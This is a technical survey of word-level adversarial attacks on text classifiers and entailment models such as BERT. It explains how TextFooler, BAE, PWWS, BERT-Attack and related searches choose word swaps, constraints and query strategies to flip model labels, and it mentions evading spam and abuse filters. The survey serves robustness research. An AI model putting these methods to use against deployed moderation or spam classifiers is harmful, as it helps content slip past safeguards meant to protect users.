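# Word-level adversarial attacks on text classifiers and textual entailment models

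## What a word-level attack is and what it is made of

A word-level adversarial attack changes a few words of a text so that a trained model gives a wrong answer, although a human reader would still give the right one. The models sort text to filter spam, flag abusive posts, score reviews or pick out fabricated news. People were evading such systems long before the systems used neural networks. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) traces the practice back to 2004, when spammers worded e-mails to get through early filters. Attacks published by researchers since 2016 automate the rewording. A program tries replacement words, checks how they affect the model's answer, and keeps the ones that move it closer to a wrong answer.

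### The two tasks

Text classification means giving a text one label from a fixed list. Sentiment analysis, the usual test case, labels a review "positive" or "negative". A neural classifier computes a probability for each label and returns the most probable one. For example, a classifier built on BERT (a language model that Google released in 2018) labels "Perfect performance by the actor" as "positive" with a probability of 99%.

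In textual entailment, also called natural language inference (NLI), a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. A premise entails a hypothesis if a person who reads the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is most likely true, which is a looser standard than logical entailment. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) gives the premise "A couple drinking wine" and the hypothesis "A couple drinking champagne", which differ by one noun. The right label is neutral, since the wine could be a Merlot. If the two sentences are swapped, the label becomes entailment, because champagne is a wine.

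Most of the work on entailment uses SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs whose premises are image captions. Its annotators assumed that both sentences describe the same event. Under that assumption, a sentence about a man holding a saxophone contradicts one about a man holding an electric guitar, even though it is logically possible for him to hold both.

### Adversarial examples, and why text differs from images

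An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model errs while the correct answer, as a human would judge it, stays the same. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) change "Perfect" to "Spotless" in the example above, and the same classifier returns "negative" with a probability of 100%. The swap was found by TextFooler, an attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* and that nearly every later paper uses as a baseline.

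The clause about the human judge is easy to overlook. A review by Shaw, Ansari and Ekin (2025), in *Adversarial natural language processing*, illustrates word-level attacks by changing "The product is excellent" to "The product is terrible". A human judge would label those two sentences differently, so a classifier should too.

The idea came from computer vision. In 2013 researchers found that well-chosen noise, too faint to see, could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* shows a picture of a pig that a classifier labels an airliner after such noise is added. Two obstacles prevent the same method from working on text.

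Words are discrete, whereas pixel values vary continuously. An attacker can therefore change an image by computing the gradient (the direction in which a tiny change to the input raises the model's error fastest) and taking a small step along it. A text model turns each word into a vector of numbers, and the attacker can compute a gradient for that vector too, but a small step from the vector for "film" usually leads to a point that doesn't correspond to any word. Tsai, Yang and Chen (2019), in *Adversarial Attack on Sentiment Classification*, took such steps anyway and then had to look for the nearest real word, which may be some distance away.

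The other obstacle is that readers can see every change to a text, so researchers need a substitute for "imperceptible". Tsai and colleagues count a change as imperceptible if people still classify the altered text correctly. TextAttack distinguishes attacks that aim for visual similarity, with a few changed characters that look like typos, from attacks that aim for similar meaning.

That distinction roughly matches the unit an attack changes. Character-level attacks edit letters, turning "perfect" into "pefrect", though critics object that a spellchecker undoes much of the damage. Sentence-level attacks rephrase whole sentences, so that "The cat sat on the mat" becomes "The mat was where the cat sat". Word-level attacks replace, insert or delete whole words. They introduce no misspellings and mostly keep the sentence's structure, so they depend on the choice of words. Some attacks mix the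 levels. For example, the method of Lei and colleagues paraphrases sentences first and then swaps words.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write the text as a sequence of n words, x₁ to xₙ. Each position i comes with a candidate set Cᵢ, the replacement words that the attack may try there. The attacker picks a wrong label y′ and a budget of m changes. In the form that Lei and colleagues gave it, the problem is then:

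> The attacker chooses at most m positions, and one word from Cᵢ for each chosen position i, to maximise p(y′ | x′), the probability the model gives the label y′ for the altered text x′.

The attack succeeds once y′ is the most probable label. Lei and colleagues also restate the problem as a choice of positions alone. Let f(A) be the highest probability of y′ that the attacker can reach by changing only words at the positions in the set A. The attacker then looks for the set of at most m positions that maximizes f. Because f already accounts for the choice of words, it is easier to prove results about this version of the problem.

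In an invented example, a sentiment classifier receives "a charming film with great acting", and the attacker has three possible swaps: charming to quaint (Q), film to picture (P), and great to fine (F). These give eight possible texts, counting the original, which is few enough to solve by hand. The label flips when the probability of "positive" falls below 0.50.

| Swaps | Text | Probability of "positive" | Label |
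|---|---|---|---|
| none | a charming film with great acting | 0.90 | positive |
| Q | a quaint film with great acting | 0.70 | positive |
| P | a charming picture with great acting | 0.88 | positive |
| F | a charming film with fine acting | 0.75 | positive |
| QP | a quaint picture with great acting | 0.65 | positive |
| QF | a quaint film with fine acting | 0.55 | positive |
| PF | a charming picture with fine acting | 0.45 | negative |
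| QPF | a quaint picture with fine acting | 0.40 | negative |

An attacker allowed only one change fails, because the best single swap, Q, lowers the score only to 0.70. With two changes, the only solution is PF, which lowers the score to 0.45, or f({film, great}) = 0.55 in the notation above. This solution leaves out Q, the strongest single swap, and includes P, which barely lowers the score on its own. The search is hard because the effect of a swap depends on which other words have changed.

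Trying all eight texts takes eight queries, but real inputs are longer. If a text has 100 words and each has 5 substitutes, every position has 6 options, including the original word, so there are 6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁷⁷, possible texts. Even with a budget, many remain. Of these texts, 500 differ from the original in exactly one word, 123,750 in two, about 20 million in three, and about 5 × 10³⁴ in twenty. A budget of twenty changes is realistic for a text of this length, since Lei and colleagues used a limit of 20%, as did Tsai and colleagues for one of their attacks.

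No known fast method finds the exact optimum either. Lei and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for a general classifier, so an algorithm that solved every instance quickly would also quickly solve many other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Their proof shows that the attack problem contains the subset-sum problem (given a list of numbers, find some that add up to a given total), and it applies even to some convex classifiers, which are mathematically much simpler than neural networks. Practical attacks therefore search only a tiny share of the possible texts, and they differ in how they choose that share.

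### What the attacker can see

The victim model is the model under attack, and how much of it the attacker can see decides which searches are possible.

In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's parameters and gradients. Before trying any swap, the attacker can run a single backward pass (the computation that produces gradients) to roughly estimate how much each of the six words in the toy sentence matters. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, regard white-box attacks as impractical against most deployed systems but useful for a company testing its own.

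In a score-based attack, the attacker sees only the probabilities that the model returns for each query. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) state this assumption in *BAE*, where the attacker can query output probabilities but has no access to parameters, gradients or training data. Such an attacker submits Q and sees 0.70, submits P and sees 0.88, and learns that "charming" was the better word to change.

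In a label-only attack, the attacker doesn't see the probabilities either. The classifier labels six of the eight toy texts "positive" and two "negative", so the attacker cannot tell that QF, at 0.55, is close to flipping the label while P, at 0.88, has made almost no progress.

In a transfer attack, the attacker searches for altered texts using other models, to which access is unrestricted, without querying the victim model. The attacker then submits these texts to the victim, hoping it makes the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues submit several altered texts to the victim for each input and count a success if any of them works.

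The literature uses terms for these attacks inconsistently. "Black-box" covers every attack that is not white-box. Score-based attacks are also called "soft-label", and label-only attacks "hard-label" or "decision-based". *LBA* (2026), which proposes a label-only attack, uses "soft-label" and "hard-label" and supplies confidence scores only to its soft-label baselines. *destroR* (2025), a robustness benchmark for Bangla, correctly classifies TextFooler and BAE as black-box attacks that need only query access. It omits that both need probabilities, so as published they would not work against a service that returns only labels. Tsai and colleagues call their "Greedy Search" a white-box attack, although it uses only the model's output score. It is safer to classify an attack by what its algorithm takes as input than by what its paper calls it.

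### How researchers score an attack

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs whose prediction the attack changes. Accuracy under attack is the model's accuracy on the whole test set after the attack. An example from TextAttack uses 200 film reviews and an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that processes a text word by word. The attack in this example edits characters, but the arithmetic is the same for word-level attacks. The model misclassified 43 reviews before the attack, which left 157 to attack and a clean accuracy of 78.5%. The attack succeeded on 128 of these and failed on 29. Its success rate was therefore 128 out of 157, or 81.5%, and the accuracy under attack was 29 out of 200, or 14.5%.

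Accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate. If an attack has the same success rate on two models, the one with lower clean accuracy will also have lower accuracy under attack.

The perturbation rate is the share of a text's words that the attack changes. In the same experiment, it averaged 15.5% over the successful attacks, or roughly three words per review, since the reviews had about 19 words each. In the toy case, PF changes two of six words, a rate of 33%. The same number of changes gives a higher rate in a shorter text. Garg and Ramakrishnan note that on TREC, a collection of brief questions, a rate of 50% means only three or four words.

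The number of queries is how many times the attacker calls the victim model, on average 32.7 per successful attack in the film-review case. This matters because a real service can limit queries or detect an unusual run of them. Jin and colleagues claim that the work their attack requires grows only linearly with the length of the text, while the number of possible texts grows exponentially.

A success rate means little without the limits placed on the attack. The greedy attack of Tsai and colleagues succeeded on 18% of inputs when it could change up to a tenth of the words, and on 65% when it could change up to a fifth. None of the four numbers involves a human reader. The swap from "excellent" to "terrible" would count as a success on all of them unless some rule in the attack had blocked it, and it takes human judges to determine whether the rules work.

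### The four components

Morris and colleagues' toolkit, also called TextAttack, reimplements 16 published attacks in one Python library. To build it, they had to work out what the attacks had in common, and they settled on four parts. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) adopted this scheme for their survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*.

The goal of an attack defines what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it predicts a particular one. These goals are the same when there are only two labels, but they differ for textual entailment with three labels, because lowering the probability of "entailment" may lead the model to predict either of the other two.

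The transformation produces the altered texts. Most word-level attacks do this by replacing a word with one from its candidate set, but the attack in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) also inserts and deletes words.

Constraints reject altered texts that differ too much from the original. A constraint may require the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one, or limit the share of words changed. Another may compare the two texts with a sentence encoder, a model that turns sentences into vectors and gives sentences with similar meanings nearby vectors. Morris and colleagues also bar every attack in the toolkit from replacing stop words such as "the" and "of". Roth and colleagues observe that weaker constraints raise the success rate but lower the quality of the altered texts.

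The search method decides which words to change, in what order, and to what. It is the part that spends the queries.

The border between transformation and constraint is partly a matter of convention. "Take the 50 nearest synonyms and drop those of the wrong part of speech" can be written as one step or two. The division is still useful because, as Roth and colleagues point out, many attacks differ in a single component, and surveys that sort whole attacks into families make them look more different than they are. It also helps clarify what a comparison between two attacks can establish. Lei and colleagues reran a greedy attack by Kuleshov and colleagues (2018) with their own candidate sets, keeping the search method and the limit of 50% of words. Accuracy under attack was 22.8% for an LSTM that detects fake news, compared with 37.0% in the original paper, and 29.2% on Yelp reviews, compared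 with 24.0%. The rerun attack was thus much stronger on the first task and somewhat weaker on the second, even though the search method was the same. The victim models also differed, so the changes cannot be attributed to the candidate sets alone.

### Nine works by component

The attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses a genetic algorithm to evolve a population of altered texts. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) takes synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2020) takes them from HowNet, a dictionary that labels each sense of a word with sememes, or minimal units of meaning.

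In the table, "word importance" is an estimate of how much the model's output depends on one word. "Counter-fitted vectors" are word vectors adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. A masked language model, such as BERT, predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides.

| Work | Goal | Transformation | Constraints | Search method | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
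| Glockner and colleagues | Test labels on fixed entailment pairs | One word swapped, from vocabulary lists and WordNet | Words known from training; rare word pairs excluded; crowd workers check each pair | None | None needed |
| Tsai and colleagues | Flip the sentiment label | Nearest neighbours among word vectors | Distance between words; share of words changed; part of speech (Greedy Search) | Word by word (Greedy Search) or gradient steps on the vectors (Global Search) | Score-based (Greedy Search); white-box (Global Search) |
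| Lei and colleagues | A chosen wrong label | Word and sentence paraphrases | Distance in meaning; language-model probability; share of words changed | Greedy, guided by gradients | White-box |
| Garg and Ramakrishnan | Any wrong label | Replacements and insertions from a masked language model | Sentence similarity; part of speech for replacements | Greedy, by word importance | Score-based |
| Zhang and colleagues | A wrong label | Replacement, insertion, deletion, with words from language models | No changes to sentiment or negation words in film reviews | Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a form of guided random walk | Score-based and white-box versions |
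| Zang and colleagues | Any wrong label | Swaps from HowNet | Part of speech | Particle swarm | Score-based |
| Alzantot and colleagues | Any wrong label | Neighbours among counter-fitted vectors | Distance between words; language model; share of words changed | Genetic algorithm | Score-based |
| Ren and colleagues | Any wrong label | WordNet synonyms; swaps of named entities | None beyond the stop-word rule | Greedy, by word importance | Score-based |
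| Jin and colleagues | Any wrong label | Neighbours among counter-fitted vectors | Distance between words; part of speech; sentence similarity | Greedy, by word importance | Score-based |

The attacks in the table seem to vary less than the number of papers suggests. Jin and Alzantot take replacement words from the same source but search differently. Garg and Ramakrishnan search much as Jin does and mainly change the source of the words. Five of the nine rows cover attacks that need only a score, and two others, Tsai's and Zhang's, each cover one score-based method and one white-box method.

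The classification is uncertain in places. Morris and colleagues list no constraint for the attack by Zang and colleagues, while Roth and colleagues list a part-of-speech rule. Neither scheme has a column for access. The access entry for Zang and colleagues' attack is an inference from its search method, since a particle swarm has to rank its texts and labels alone would give it almost no basis for doing so.

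The first row, unlike the others, is a fixed test set that was not built by searching against a particular model. Glockner and colleagues generated 8,193 sentence pairs once, each pair differing in a single word or short noun phrase, and ran several entailment models on all of them. Most of their swaps also change the right answer, because 7,164 of the pairs are contradictions, made by replacing a word with one that is incompatible with it. The test set therefore mostly catches models that fail to change their answer when they should, while the attacks in the other rows look for unwarranted changes.

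## Replacement words from dictionaries, word vectors and sememes

The simplest way to find candidate replacements for a word is to look it up and ignore the sentence around it. "Film" then gets the same candidates in a movie review as in a chemistry paper. A program can build each list once and reuse it for every text, which Roth and colleagues note is impossible when a language model proposes words from context. But the list mixes candidates for all of the word's meanings, so most attacks filter it before using it.

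### Synonyms from WordNet

WordNet groups English words into synonym sets, one for each meaning. A word with several meanings, or senses, belongs to several sets. For example, "film" shares one set with "movie" and "picture", and another set covers its sense of a thin coating. Each set has a part of speech.

The attack by Ren and colleagues, usually called PWWS, collects all the WordNet synonyms of a word. The paper describes no step that picks the right sense or checks the part of speech. In one film review, the attack changed "funny" to "laughable", and an LSTM's label changed from positive with a probability of 97% to negative with 75%. The two words are synonyms when both mean "amusing", but a film described as laughable is usually bad, so it's debatable whether the correct label stayed the same.

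PWWS treats names separately from other words. It replaces a name with the most frequent name of the same type that never occurs in texts of the true class, so a place name replaces another place name. The sentence stays grammatical but now refers to a different place.

Other attacks also filter candidates by part of speech. *SemAttack* (2022) counts the parts of speech among all the synonyms that WordNet returns and keeps only the synonyms with the most common one. This removes stray entries but ignores how the word is used in the sentence. "Show" has many more senses as a verb than as a noun, so the rule would probably offer verbs even for "the show was dull". *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm* (2021) avoids this by tagging the words of the sentence first, then merging candidates from WordNet and HowNet.

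A part-of-speech filter cannot separate two senses of a word that have the same part of speech. Jin and colleagues report that their attack, which takes its candidates from word vectors, turned "One man shows the ransom money to the other" into "One man testify the ransom money to the other". Both words are verbs, but "show" does not mean "testify to" in this sentence, though it can in others.

WordNet also lacks synonyms for some words, particularly proper nouns, and has few for many others. Attackers still use it. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) replaces words with their closest WordNet synonyms. One of its examples changes "Hi" to "Hello", and another only lowercases the first letter of "Average".

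### Why ordinary word vectors confuse synonyms with antonyms

Word vectors offer candidates for many more words. A program learns the vectors from a large collection of text. It gives nearby vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, on the assumption that their meanings are similar. But antonyms also occur in similar contexts, so their vectors can be close too. For example, almost any sentence about an "expensive hotel" would still make sense with "inexpensive" instead.

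Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, list the nearest neighbours of three words in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, before and after their correction:

| Word | Neighbours before | Neighbours after |
|---|---|---|
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
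| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

An attack that used the first list could replace "expensive" with "inexpensive". The second list is much better, though "BBC" is still not a synonym of "British".

Mrkšić and colleagues weren't thinking of attacks. They wanted a restaurant assistant that would recognise "pricey" as "expensive" without also accepting "cheaper".

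### How counter-fitting works

Counter-fitting starts from finished vectors and moves them, guided by a list of known synonym pairs and a list of known antonym pairs. The distance between two words is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Write d for the distance between two words before the procedure and d′ for the distance after it. The procedure minimises the sum of three terms:

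> Antonym repel: the sum of max(0, 1 − d′) over all antonym pairs
>
> Synonym attract: the sum of max(0, d′ − 0) over all synonym pairs
>
> Vector space preservation: the sum of max(0, d′ − d) over all pairs that were close neighbours at the start

The 1 in the first term is the target minimum distance between antonyms, and the 0 in the second is the target maximum distance between synonyms. If "expensive" and "inexpensive" are 0.3 apart, the pair adds 0.7 to the first term. This penalty shrinks as their vectors move apart and reaches zero when they are at a right angle. If "expensive" and "costly" are 0.4 apart, the pair adds 0.4 to the second term, and this penalty reaches zero only when their vectors point the same way.

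The third term preserves the information that the original vectors captured from text. Without it, a word could move towards its listed synonyms and away from its other neighbours. If two words started 0.15 apart and are now 0.25 apart, the term adds a penalty of 0.10. It adds no penalty for neighbours that have moved closer together. To save time, the procedure checks only pairs that started within a distance of 0.2.

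All three terms have equal weight. Twenty passes of gradient descent take less than two minutes on a laptop, which helps explain why attackers could adopt the method easily.

The word lists, drawn from WordNet and the paraphrase database PPDB, contain 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. Many words therefore appear in few pairs or none, and their vectors move only because neighbouring vectors do.

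Mrkšić and colleagues measured the effect on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people had rated for similarity of meaning. The rank correlation between the ratings and the GloVe distances rose from 0.41 to 0.58. For Paragram, a set of vectors already specialised for similarity, it rose from 0.69 to 0.74. An average human annotator reaches 0.78. WordNet's antonyms alone raised the GloVe correlation to 0.52 and PPDB's synonyms alone raised it to 0.46, so pushing antonyms apart mattered more than pulling synonyms together.

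In a check of 17 word pairs on which the Paragram vectors had been badly wrong, counter-fitting fixed only eight. Five of those eight were on neither word list, so the indirect movement does help. Counter-fitting corrected "sunrise" and "sunset", but still ranked "bride" and "groom" as far too similar, along with "breakfast" and "dinner". An attack can still treat such pairs as synonyms.

### From vectors to a candidate list

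An attack selects replacement words from the vectors by limiting how many neighbours it takes and how far away they may be. Alzantot and colleagues take the eight nearest words and drop any at a Euclidean (straight-line) distance above 0.5. Jin and colleagues take up to 50 words with a cosine similarity above 0.7. If all vectors have length one, a Euclidean distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.875, so both of Alzantot's limits are stricter. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022) uses Alzantot's limits to define the synonyms that its defence should treat alike.

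The limits given in a paper sometimes differ from those in its code. According to TextAttack, the released code for TextFooler, Jin's attack, used a minimum cosine similarity of 0.5, while the paper gives 0.7. Anyone who rebuilds the attack from the paper will therefore get shorter lists of replacement words.

Each word also has only one vector for all its senses. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) lists 30 counter-fitted neighbours of "on". They include "concerning" (as in "a book on whales"), "dated" ("on 5 May") and "onto" ("on the table"), as well as the French "sur" and the Spanish "sobre". At most a few of the 30 would fit any one sentence. Attacks usually aren't allowed to change stop words such as "on", but ordinary nouns and verbs have the same problem.

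### Sememes from HowNet

HowNet describes the senses of more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with a fixed stock of about 2,000 sememes.

Under Zang and colleagues' sememe-based substitution rule, word w may replace word v if at least one sense of w has exactly the same sememes as at least one sense of v. The attack changes only content words (mostly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and requires the replacement to have the same part of speech. It reduces each word to its dictionary form before the lookup and restores the ending afterwards, so candidates for "break" can be used for "breaks" without a grammatical mistake.

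The rule compares senses but doesn't check which sense the sentence uses. In an invented example, "bank" has one sense labelled {institution, money} and another labelled {land, water}, and "shore" has a sense labelled {land, water}. The rule then allows "shore" as a replacement in "The bank approved the loan". Roth and colleagues see the same weakness in synonym lists generally and find that the constraints meant to fix it don't work very well.

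### "Pie" in three candidate sets

Zang and colleagues looked up replacements for "pie" in each source, using a sentence about a woman who breaks a pie dish. The word-vector row follows Alzantot's method, including its language-model filter.

| Source | Candidates for "pie" |
|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | tart, pizza, apple, shoemaker, cake, cheesecake |
| WordNet | none |
| HowNet | cheese, popcorn, ham, cream, cake, pizza, chocolate and more than 50 others |

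"Shoemaker" is a wrong-sense candidate, probably because "cobbler" means both a fruit dessert and a person who mends shoes but has only one vector. If counter-fitting pulls that vector towards "pie" for one sense and towards "shoemaker" for the other, "pie" and "shoemaker" end up close together. The explanation for "apple" is probably simpler: it often appears next to "pie".

Zang and colleagues conclude that only HowNet finds many appropriate substitutes, but this overstates how appropriate they are. HowNet's substitutes for "pie" include "cheese" and "popcorn" because its labels are too coarse to tell these foods apart. This hardly matters in a sentiment task, since a sentence about a broken pie dish is just as negative if "pie" becomes "cheese". In textual entailment, such a substitution can change the right answer. Jin and colleagues give the example of a premise about a running kid,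 which entails "a kid is running" but is neutral towards "a girl is running".

### The filters and what they compute

The part-of-speech filter uses a tagger, a program that labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, and rejects candidates whose label differs from the original word's. This mainly protects grammar. TextAttack's version of TextFooler also lets nouns and verbs replace each other, as TextFooler's released code does. Allowing these swaps may explain an error Jin and colleagues report, in which "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle".

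TextFooler's sentence-encoder filter compares the whole text before and after the substitution. It encodes both versions with the Universal Sentence Encoder and rejects the candidate if the angle between the two vectors is too large. TextAttack reports that the original code computed the similarity as one minus the angle in radians and mistakenly did not divide the angle by π. With a threshold of 0.5, the code allowed angles up to about 29 degrees. The same threshold with the correct formula would have allowed angles up to 90 degrees and blocked very little. TextAttack keeps the original behaviour by setting the threshold to 0.84.

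TextFooler compares each new version with the text left by earlier swaps, not with the original. Several swaps can therefore each pass the test but together move the final text further from the original than the limit for a single swap.

Jin and colleagues ran their attack on BERT with and without this filter. In a phrase about "expressive" faces, the attack replaced the adjective with the noun "diction" when the filter was off and with another adjective, "affective", when it was on. On short film reviews, accuracy under attack was 11.5% with the filter and 6.2% without it, so the filter does stop some attacks. On SNLI it made almost no difference (4.0% with the filter and 3.6% without). Jin and colleagues explain that the encoder reacts less to changes of meaning in sentences under about 20 words.

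A language-model filter computes how probable a word is in its surroundings. Alzantot and colleagues put each of the eight or fewer neighbours into the sentence, score it with a model trained on a billion words of text, and keep the best four. Because the filter ranks candidates and sets no minimum score, it keeps four poor candidates if there are no better ones. It also measures fluency rather than meaning, so it can rate both "terrible" and "wonderful" as quite probable after "the acting was". It doesn't reliably ensure fluency either, and in one of their examples "the one part I considered slightly funny" became "the one part I regarded slightly funny".

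### What a larger candidate set gains and costs

Zang and colleagues counted the candidates each source offers per word and ran the same greedy search with all three. The table shows the average number of candidates, followed by the attack success rate against BERT. IMDB contains long film reviews, and SST-2 contains single sentences from reviews.

| Source | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
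| Counter-fitted vectors with language model | 3.44; 62.5% | 3.27; 56.2% | 3.42; 42.4% |
| WordNet | 3.55; 73.0% | 3.08; 64.6% | 3.14; 52.7% |
| HowNet | 13.92; 80.5% | 10.97; 74.8% | 12.87; 66.3% |

HowNet provides three to four times as many replacement words as the other two sources, and the difference multiplies with each word that can be replaced. If ten words each have the average number of replacements for SST-2, the word vectors allow about 2 million different texts and HowNet allows about 60 billion. More texts give the search more chances to find one that the model misclassifies.

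WordNet and the word vectors offer about equally many candidates, yet the attack with WordNet succeeds 8 to 11 percentage points more often, so the number of candidates doesn't fully explain the success rates. The WordNet attack may succeed more often because it has no distance limit or language-model filter, so its candidates may be stranger words that the attacked model handles badly.

These greedy results are also the safest to compare, because the paper gives the same six success rates for the genetic algorithm with HowNet and the particle swarm with vectors, which is probably a copying error. The particle-swarm attack belongs with the other population searches.

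The main drawback of a larger set is that it contains more bad candidates. When Zang and colleagues loosened the limits on the vector method, its success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of successful attacks that human judges said kept the right label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. With HowNet's larger set, the share was 72.0%. That comparison covers only sentiment, where swapping one food for another does not change the label.

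A longer list also takes more queries at each position, since a greedy attack tries every word on it. The total can still fall, because stronger candidates end the attack sooner. When Jin and colleagues removed the sentence-encoder filter, the average number of queries per short film review dropped from 166 to 131, and the perturbation rate dropped from 16.7% to 14.8%. The attack looked more efficient by both measures, although it was choosing worse words. For this reason, TextAttack advises against comparing attacks as published.

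## Replacement words proposed by language models

Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack, BAE, takes its candidate words from a masked language model instead of a synonym list. They explain this choice with the sentence "The restaurant service was poor". A synonym list might include "broke" as a replacement for "poor", because both words can describe a person without money. A masked language model is more likely to produce "terrible", because its predictions depend on the rest of the sentence.

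### How a masked language model fills a blank

BERT learned to predict hidden words from about two billion words of text. To get candidates for one position, an attacker replaces the word there with a marker for a blank and runs the model. The model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the attacker keeps the K most probable entries. In the notation used earlier:

> Cᵢ contains the K vocabulary entries z with the highest p(z | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ ___ xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ).

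The original word xᵢ does not appear in this formula, so its meaning has no effect on the ranking. Both "good" and "bad" fit the blank in "the food was ___", and a model that predicts missing words well should give both a high probability. An attack on a sentiment classifier will then favour "bad", which lowers the probability of "positive" but also changes the correct label. An attack that uses a masked language model therefore needs another way to preserve meaning.

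### BAE

BAE works through a text as follows:

1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. Jin and colleagues rank words in much the same way in TextFooler.
2. Starting with the most important word, it puts a blank in the word's place or adds a blank directly to its left or right.
3. It takes BERT's 50 most probable words for the blank.
4. It drops stop words and any candidate that brings the sentence-encoder similarity between the new text and the original below 0.8. A replacement must also have the same part of speech as the original word. In sentiment tasks, BAE uses counter-fitted vectors to remove antonyms.
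5. It queries the victim model with each remaining candidate. If any of them change the label, BAE returns the one whose text is most similar to the original. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability the most and moves on to the next word.

The attack fails if it runs out of words. Garg and Ramakrishnan tested four modes, which differ in the edits they allow at each word. The table shows how each mode and TextFooler altered "This film offers many delights and surprises". A BERT classifier labeled all five altered versions "negative".

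| Attack | Edit at each word | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Replace | This flick citations disparate revel and surprises |
| BAE-R | Replace | This movie offers enough delights and surprises |
| BAE-I | Insert a word beside it | This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises |
| BAE-R/I | Replace or insert | This lovely film serves several pleasure and surprises |
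| BAE-R+I | Replace, then insert | This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises |

The last version is a clear adversarial example because it is even more positive than the original. The others are less clear, since "several pleasure" is ungrammatical and a "film platform" is not a film.

Garg and Ramakrishnan attacked an LSTM, a convolutional network and BERT on seven datasets. Three of these (Amazon, Yelp and IMDB) have only 100 test sentences each. The sentences average 10 to 18 words, so the results don't apply to the long IMDB reviews used in other studies. The table gives BERT's accuracy, in per cent, on the four larger test sets. MR contains short film reviews, MPQA contains phrases that express opinions, Subj contains sentences labelled as subjective or objective, and TREC contains questions of six types.

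| Dataset | No attack | TextFooler | BAE-R | BAE-I | BAE-R/I | BAE-R+I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 85.3 | 30.7 | 44.1 | 32.1 | 20.3 | 19.2 |
| MPQA | 90.7 | 36.2 | 43.9 | 33.5 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Subj | 97.0 | 69.5 | 77.2 | 74.6 | 64.0 | 58.5 |
| TREC | 97.6 | 42.8 | 37.2 | 32.2 | 23.6 | 20.2 |

BAE-R is the closest match to TextFooler because both only replace words. Against BERT, BAE-R was the weaker attack on six of the seven datasets, all but TREC. Against the other two models, it was stronger in 13 of 14 comparisons. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that a BERT classifier is harder to fool with words proposed by BERT because the classifier and the masked language model had the same parameters before fine-tuning.

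Most of BAE's advantage over TextFooler against BERT comes from insertion. On MR, BAE-R/I succeeded on 24.3% of the test reviews where replacement alone failed, and on 12.9% where insertion alone failed. The modes that combine replacement with insertion also have more freedom than TextFooler. For example, BAE-R+I can make two edits at every word.

BAE-R scored best of the three attacks in human ratings. Three annotators judged the sentiment of original and altered sentences, using 100 samples from each of three datasets. They gave the correct label to 90–96% of the originals, 84–85% of the BAE-R texts, 79–84% of the BAE-R+I texts and 79–83% of the TextFooler texts. They also rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for how natural it looked. On two of the datasets, the originals averaged about 4.3, BAE-R 3.9, BAE-R+I 3.7 and TextFooler between 3.2 and 3.4. The language model's replacements looked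 more natural than TextFooler's, but their advantage in keeping the label was smaller, at 1 to 6 percentage points for BAE-R.

The sentence encoder ranked the two modes in the opposite order, giving BAE-R+I a higher similarity to the original than BAE-R on every dataset. This is probably because inserting words leaves more of the original text in place. Garg and Ramakrishnan take the reversal as evidence that the encoder is a poor substitute for human judges. In their results for BERT, BAE-R scores lower on similarity than TextFooler on five of the seven datasets, although they state that every BAE mode scores higher.

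### BERT-Attack leaves the word in place

In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) tried to prevent the loss of meaning by keeping the original word in the input. Their attack runs BERT on the unaltered sentence and takes the K most probable words at that position as candidate replacements. If "cat" is masked in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well, but leaving "cat" in shifts the predictions towards words related to it.

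This also saves computation. One run of BERT on the original text gives candidates for every position, whereas BAE has to run the model again for each new blank. But the candidates don't reflect earlier swaps.

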